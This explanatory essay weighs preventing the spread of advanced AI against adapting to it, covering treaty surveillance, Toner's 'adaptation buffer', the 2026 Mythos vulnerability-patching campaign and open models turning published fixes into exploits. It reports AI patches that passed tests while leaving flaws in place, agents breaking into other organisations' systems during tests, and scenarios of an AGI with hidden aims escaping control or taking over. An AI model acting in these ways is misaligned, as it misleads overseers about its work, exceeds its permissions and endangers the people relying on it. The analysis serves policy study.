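Even constant surveillance of everyone might not stop someone from building AGI. A camera can show a person assembling a bomb, but a programmer training a dangerous model looks much like one training a harmless model. The authorities would have to monitor what runs on private computers and understand it well enough to recognise a new method. They would also make mistakes. If they wrongly flagged one person in 10,000 each year, there would be about 800,000 false alarms a year worldwide.

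### The price

Scher and colleagues list many of the drawbacks of their own plan. The world would give up benefits from more capable AI, including some that would save lives. The United States would lose its technological lead, inspections might expose secrets, and investors who had paid for data centres would lose money. If the danger turned out to be smaller than Scher and colleagues think, people would have accepted these losses for very little benefit.

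The treaty could also lead to violence. Scher and colleagues would start with diplomacy and sanctions against a state that broke the rules, but would allow members to go further to disrupt its project. Barnett says that extreme cases might need military force. A strike on a data centre could start a wider war. It would also make little sense against five people with two servers, since the local police could arrest them if they knew where to look.

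Civil libertarians will object more to tracking researchers than to tracking chips. Under the treaty, a scientist who had done nothing wrong might have to attend interviews about their work and tell a government agency whenever they changed jobs. Scher and colleagues reply that governments already carry out extensive surveillance, inspect nuclear plants and restrict some publications. They add that keeping the powers narrow and being open about their use would reduce abuse. These precedents show that such powers can exist in a democracy, but not that new ones would stay narrow. The treaty lets officials widen the definition of restricted research as conditions change, and they would probably need to.

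The drafters agree that restrictions on research like theirs are normally a bad idea, but argue that limiting chips alone would fail because better algorithms would make up for the missing compute. That argument is good if the aim is to hold AI at its present level for decades, but much weaker if a government wants only to slow the large companies for a year or two. The restrictions could also cover research that makes AI safer, since the same experiment can help people both understand a model and improve it.

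Under the treaty, the United States and China could each veto decisions by the body that sets the limits, and everyone else would depend on them for permission. Scher and colleagues argue that having no treaty would be worse, because they expect that a private company would then build superintelligence, perhaps leaving between one and ten people in control of it. Sen. Bernie Sanders makes a similar argument in a statement from his office, saying that humanity's future can't be left to "a handful of Big Tech oligarchs".

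This answer is strongest against the large companies. A ban that stopped only small developers would leave those companies in charge and remove some of their potential rivals. MIRI's treaty would avoid this by stopping everyone, but Barnett's early measures might not. If small buyers had to rent chips instead of owning them, cloud companies would decide who could use advanced hardware and could see how much each customer used. Several of these cloud companies also build AI.

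The burden of monitoring also depends on how small a developer governments want to catch. Regulating clusters of a thousand H100s would affect few private owners but miss the sixteen-chip group. Lowering the limit to eight H100s would cover many university laboratories and small firms, and would require thousands of inspections of people doing ordinary work. To cover a single gaming card, the authorities would have to inspect people's homes.

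## If small groups cannot be stopped, what would limit the harm?

A government that could not find a small group, or did not want to search people's homes for gaming cards, could still prepare for what the group might do. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) calls this adaptation, which means reducing the harm from a capability that has already spread. The paper argues that controlling who has advanced AI becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows, and that such control blocks good uses along with bad ones. Adaptation can mean avoiding a harmful use, defending against it or repairing the damage. For example, if criminals attacked hospital computers, police could try to deter them, the hospital could fix its software, and staff could work from paper records while they restored the system.

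### The adaptation buffer

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time between a capability's first appearance in the leading models and its wide availability. During that time, people know roughly what criminals will soon be able to do and can build defences against it.

Her argument concerns dangers that arise at a fixed level of capability, such as a model that could help a novice make smallpox. The cost of reaching such a level keeps falling, so nuclear-style controls suit AI poorly. She imagines a world in which a bomb needs less uranium every year. Inspectors would begin by watching enrichment plants but would eventually have to watch anyone who owned a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains a little uranium.

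Toner supports lengthening the buffer by delaying wide access, for example by keeping new models private for a while, and by recognising dangers earlier, so that work on defences can start before the capability fully exists. Writing about its Deep Research system, OpenAI said its models were "on the cusp" of giving novices meaningful help with known biological threats. Toner took that as a sign that the buffer for this danger had already begun.

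The length of the buffer depends heavily on whether companies publish their models. They do now, and AISI puts the lag for cyber skills at four to seven months. If companies stopped and small groups had to train their own models, the buffer could last for years.

The buffer could also disappear. Toner worries that somebody will find a technique that suddenly makes models people have already downloaded much better at hacking. If a small team discovered a new design for general AI, as Byrnes expects, there would be no buffer, because no large company would have had the capability first.

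Toner also limits the argument to misuse. Societies have often adapted to the misuse of dangerous tools, but they have no experience with machines more capable than people, and she is much less hopeful that adaptation would work against an AI takeover. Her argument therefore doesn't cover a careless group that lost control of its own AGI.

### Patching software before open models catch up

There has already been one real test, in cybersecurity. For about five months in 2026, Anthropic's roughly 50 partners had Claude Mythos Preview while the public did not yet have GLM-5.3.

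The partners found flaws very quickly. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) reports that Anthropic counted at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July. Epoch AI (2026) found that notable organisations published around 1,550 serious flaws in June, more than three times the monthly record before Mythos. Microsoft fixed a record 1,413 flaws in October (Kovacs, 2026, *Microsoft Patches Record 1,413 Vulnerabilities, Including Exploited Windows Zero-Day*).

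Fixing them has been much slower. As early as May, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) named verifying, reporting and patching as the new limits on progress. Outsiders can measure this only for open-source software, because companies such as Microsoft and Cisco fix many of their own flaws without saying who found them. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, gives Anthropic's open-source figures for 2 November:

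| Stage | Flaws |
|---|---|
| AI reported a possible flaw | 37,966 |
| Anthropic told the software's maintainers | 5,087 |
| Maintainers released a fix | 629 |

Maintainers had fixed about one in eight of the flaws they knew about. The security company VulnCheck counts only 217 fixes because it uses a narrower label in Anthropic's records. VulnCheck sells vulnerability data, so it has a commercial interest in the subject, but Anthropic's own figure is also low. Anthropic's figure should rise, since many of the reports are recent and, as Anthropic notes, patches take a long time to create.

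Many maintainers are volunteers, and checking a false alarm can take them hours. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the widely used curl project, received reports of five supposedly confirmed flaws from Mythos. His team checked them and confirmed only one, which was of low severity.

A released fix works only once people install it. Poireault (2026) reports in *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody’s Finds* that the median time to patch flaws that attackers are known to be using is 87 days. If the same delay applied to flaws found by Mythos, it would use up more than half of a five-month buffer.

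AI could speed up the repairs, but unsupervised models are not yet reliable at this. In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet asked ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to fix six serious flaws. The models seldom closed every route to an attack without changing how the program behaved. Some of their patches passed the tests but left the underlying problem in place. The researchers chose complicated flaws, and both companies have since released better models, so the results may understate how well current models handle routine repairs.

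It is hard to say whether the head start prevented many attacks. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) had identified 442 published flaws credited to Anthropic by November, and attackers were known to have exploited only two. Defenders may have fixed the rest in time, or most of them may never have been much use to an attacker.

### When a fix helps the attacker

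Attackers can also use a published fix to find the flaw it repairs. The time between a fix becoming public and users receiving it is called the patch gap. Attackers have long known about this gap, but few had the skill to exploit a flaw before it closed. In a 2020 study by the security firm Mandiant, which Anthropic cites, 16 of 25 flaws took a month or more to exploit.

Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, tested for Epoch AI whether an open model had changed this. GLM-5.3 produced working attacks against all six versions of the Firefox browser released between 17 September and 26 October, using only information that was public when each version came out. An attack cost about $1,000 in compute. The researchers allowed up to 48 hours per attack, and the fastest took 12. They spent more than $100,000 in total on Firefox, including preparation.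 They spent a similar amount on Google's Chrome browser without success.

Firefox and Chrome now send out updates every week, but an attacker who needs two days to build an exploit can still have most of a week to use it. Ament and colleagues suggest keeping fixes private until they are ready to ship, and shipping them sooner. Secrecy may not help for long, however. Schneier (2026), in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, cites a programmer's report that AI agents could find a flaw from little more than a rumour about it.

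The study also suggests that the buffer for this skill was short. Mythos Preview, a closed model, had built working attacks from 8 of 18 Firefox fixes by June, and the open model built its six only a few months later. The two tests differ too much to give an exact lag.

Ament and colleagues' result covers only the stage after a defender has found a flaw and written the fix. They make no claim about whether open models help attackers or defenders more overall. Attackers can have the advantage once a fix is written, even if defenders are faster at finding flaws, and a large repair campaign gives attackers more fixes to study. A company could remove most of this advantage by delivering its updates within hours.

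### Would a small group meet stronger defenders?

Some people expect small developers to do limited damage because the large companies' stronger AI will already have fixed vulnerable networks and will be watching for attacks.

Toner thinks this head start can help in some cases, and would make it one part of preparing for the technology to spread. But even the best defensive AI can't protect a hospital that hasn't installed it. The argument also depends on several assumptions.

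To limit the harm, defence has to keep pace with attack. That seems plausible for software, because one good fix can protect every copy of a program, and its developer can test new code before anyone else sees it. It is less plausible for disease. A better AI might design a vaccine within days, but people would still have to test it, manufacture it and give it to billions of others while the infection spread.

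The leading companies' systems also have to be safe. An AI that guards power grids and hospitals needs extensive access to them. If it had hidden aims, the public would be giving a stronger AGI more control to protect itself from a small group's. The companies have not yet given much reason to trust their systems, since their agents have broken into other organisations' systems during tests.

Finally, somebody has to use these systems for defence, including for people who can't pay much. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes one attempt to give security teams stronger tools than the public has. Anthropic's ordinary models block most cyber work, but vetted teams can apply for one of three levels of access with fewer restrictions. The Hacker News reports a test of 50 tasks on Claude Opus 5.5. The safeguards blocked an ordinary user on every task, a team with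 basic defensive access on 46, and a team approved to carry out authorised attacks on none.

Vetting keeps some dangerous help from criminals, but it takes time, and a village school is unlikely to have a security team that could apply. *The Exploit Was the Bottleneck* (Ezra and Zhang, 2026) describes a late-summer campaign in which one person used a cheap open model to break into 395 organisations, half of them schools. The figure comes from the security company GreyNoise, and Ezra and Zhang write for an investment firm. The flaws this person exploited had been public for only four days, so better AI elsewhere did little for organisations that hadn't yet repaired their servers.

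Open models can help defenders who lack special access. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face used the open model GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a breach linked to OpenAI. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, says systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. Another expert in the article considers this overstated.

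### Resilience and its demands on government

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, want resilience to become central to AI policy. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and very capable models to remain widely available. They want other defences as well as model alignment, and they call resilience the most neglected. In November they announced STABL, a research organisation that will work on resilience and related questions.

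Kapoor and Narayanan had made the case against nonproliferation earlier in 2026, in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They object to "extraordinary" government action, meaning action that restricts people before any harm has occurred, burdens people who aren't responsible for the harm, or bypasses normal democratic procedure. The more of these features a measure has, the stronger they think its justification should be. They accept some mild measures, including testing before release and export controls on chips.

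Their practical objection is that nonproliferation depends on a single chokepoint. Open models are only months behind the leading ones, so a government that wanted to keep a capability scarce would have to license releases and restrict published weights, and tighten these controls as AI improved. One discovery that made training much cheaper could still defeat the controls, and a society that had relied on scarcity and neglected its defences would suffer more.

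Kapoor and Narayanan's best precedent is the fuzzer, a program that feeds other software huge numbers of strange inputs to see what breaks. For years, fuzzers have been far better than people at finding certain flaws, and anyone can download one. They became mainly a defensive tool, partly because developers can run them with full access to their own code. The transition to a networked world was still rough, and teenagers took large websites offline. The comparison is also incomplete, because a fuzzer only finds flaws, while GLM-5.3 can also turn them into attacks.

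Kapoor and Narayanan's wider theory creates a problem for their remedy. They believe AI changes society slowly because organisations take a long time to change how they work. A hospital trying to improve its security would face the same delay, but they acknowledge that an attacker doesn't have to wait for any organisation to adopt AI. The longer institutions take to improve their defences, the longer the buffer has to be.

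Advocates of resilience also acknowledge that governments have done little so far. Resilience needs legislators to provide money and many agencies, companies and local bodies to cooperate, which the American federal government is not known for doing well. Restricting a few AI companies looks easier because a president can sometimes do it alone.

Biology offers more places to intervene than computing does. A person with perfect instructions for making a pathogen still needs materials, equipment and practical skill, as Aum Shinrikyo found. Companies that sell synthetic DNA can check their orders, and health services can watch for unusual outbreaks and stockpile masks. These measures also help against natural epidemics and attackers who never used AI. An AGI that escaped from a small group would need chips to run on and money to pay for them, so cloud companies and banks might notice it.

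### Defensive acceleration

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the blockchain network Ethereum, is more enthusiastic about technology. His 2023 essay *My techno-optimism* proposed "d/acc", in which the "d" can stand for defensive, decentralised or democratic, and "acc" stands for acceleration. He argues that developers should speed up technologies that make it easier to protect people than to attack them. He also wants defences that work without a central authority deciding who is trustworthy.

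Buterin's examples include infrastructure that keeps working in a disaster, cleaner indoor air, better vaccines, more secure software, and tools that help people judge whether information is true. An air filter in a school, for instance, protects everyone in the room from engineered viruses and ordinary colds. It can't hurt anybody, and its owner doesn't need a government's permission to use it.

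Much of AI is harder to classify as defensive or offensive. The same model can repair a network or break into it, so speeding up "defensive AI" may also speed up attacks. Investors and governments would also have to pay for protections that benefit people who never bought them, as with many public health measures.

In a follow-up essay in January 2025, Buterin also considered what to do if very capable AI arrived before the defences were ready. He suggested making users legally liable for harm. If that weren't enough, he would want the world to be able to cut its available AI computing power by 90 to 99 percent for a year or two, using controls built into industrial-scale chips. This would slow the large companies and allow more time to prepare defences, but it would probably not affect hardware that a small group already owned.

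### Harms that allow no recovery

The strongest objection to all these proposals is that some disasters would leave nobody able to adapt. A company can restore its files after a cyberattack and fix the flaw that let the attacker in. Society would have no such second chance after a pandemic that killed most people, or after an AGI took permanent control. Bostrom's example of easily made nuclear weapons is an extreme case, because no practical building programme could protect every city from them.

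Attackers also need to succeed only once. If a network has 200 usable flaws and its owner has a 99 percent chance of fixing each one in time, there is an 87 percent chance that at least one remains, by the same arithmetic as Torres's doomsday buttons.

Supporters of resilience can answer that a single flaw shouldn't be enough for an attack to succeed. If an attacker must get past four independent barriers, each of which stops 70 percent of attempts, the attack succeeds with probability $0.3^4$, or about 0.8 percent. A thousand attempts would still produce about eight successes, and ten thousand would produce about 81. Two more barriers of the same quality would reduce the 81 to about seven. On these invented numbers, defenders need roughly two more barriers for every tenfold increase in attempts to keep the number of successes about the same.

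This is encouraging if each success does limited damage, but it doesn't help if a single success would kill everyone. Real barriers also aren't independent, since an AI clever enough to get past one is more likely to get past the next. Multiplying the chances of getting past each barrier could greatly underestimate the risk from an AGI that can plan around its opponents.

Toner accepts that even one attack might kill millions of people, and she thinks our chances would be poor if AI advanced so fast that several new threats arrived within a few years. She still prefers adaptation because she thinks indefinite nonproliferation would greatly restrict freedom and eventually fail anyway.

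### What each side has to believe

People disagree partly because they weigh privacy and safety differently, but much of the disagreement depends on factual questions whose answers differ for software, disease and AGI.

| Question | To rely on preparing for spread | To rely on preventing it |
|---|---|---|
| Does attack or defence gain more from better AI? | Defence can keep pace, at least after a difficult period | Attack gains more in at least one area that matters |
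| How bad can one successful attack be? | Bad, but society can recover | So bad that recovery is impossible |
| How long can governments keep a capability scarce? | Perhaps months, with growing intrusion after that | Long enough to find a lasting solution |
| Will institutions prepare in time? | Yes, including small and poor ones | No, or not reliably |
| Who could contain a small group's AGI? | Defenders with safer and stronger AI | Possibly nobody |

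Someone could reasonably favour preparing for cyberattacks but preventing AGI. Software developers get many chances to learn from failed defences, whereas there might be no chance to learn after an AGI first escaped control. But prevention would be both most needed and hardest if some design for AGI could run on a few chips.

The two sides disagree less about delay. Toner finds that many people who argue for nonproliferation really want a year or two more before a capability spreads, and that they worry about takeover at least as much as about terrorists. She supports short delays too. If Z.ai had held back GLM-5.3 for a year, defenders would have had about seventeen months after the Mythos announcement instead of five. The extra year would have been valuable if schools and hospitals had used it to repair their systems, but they might have waited for the first attacks.
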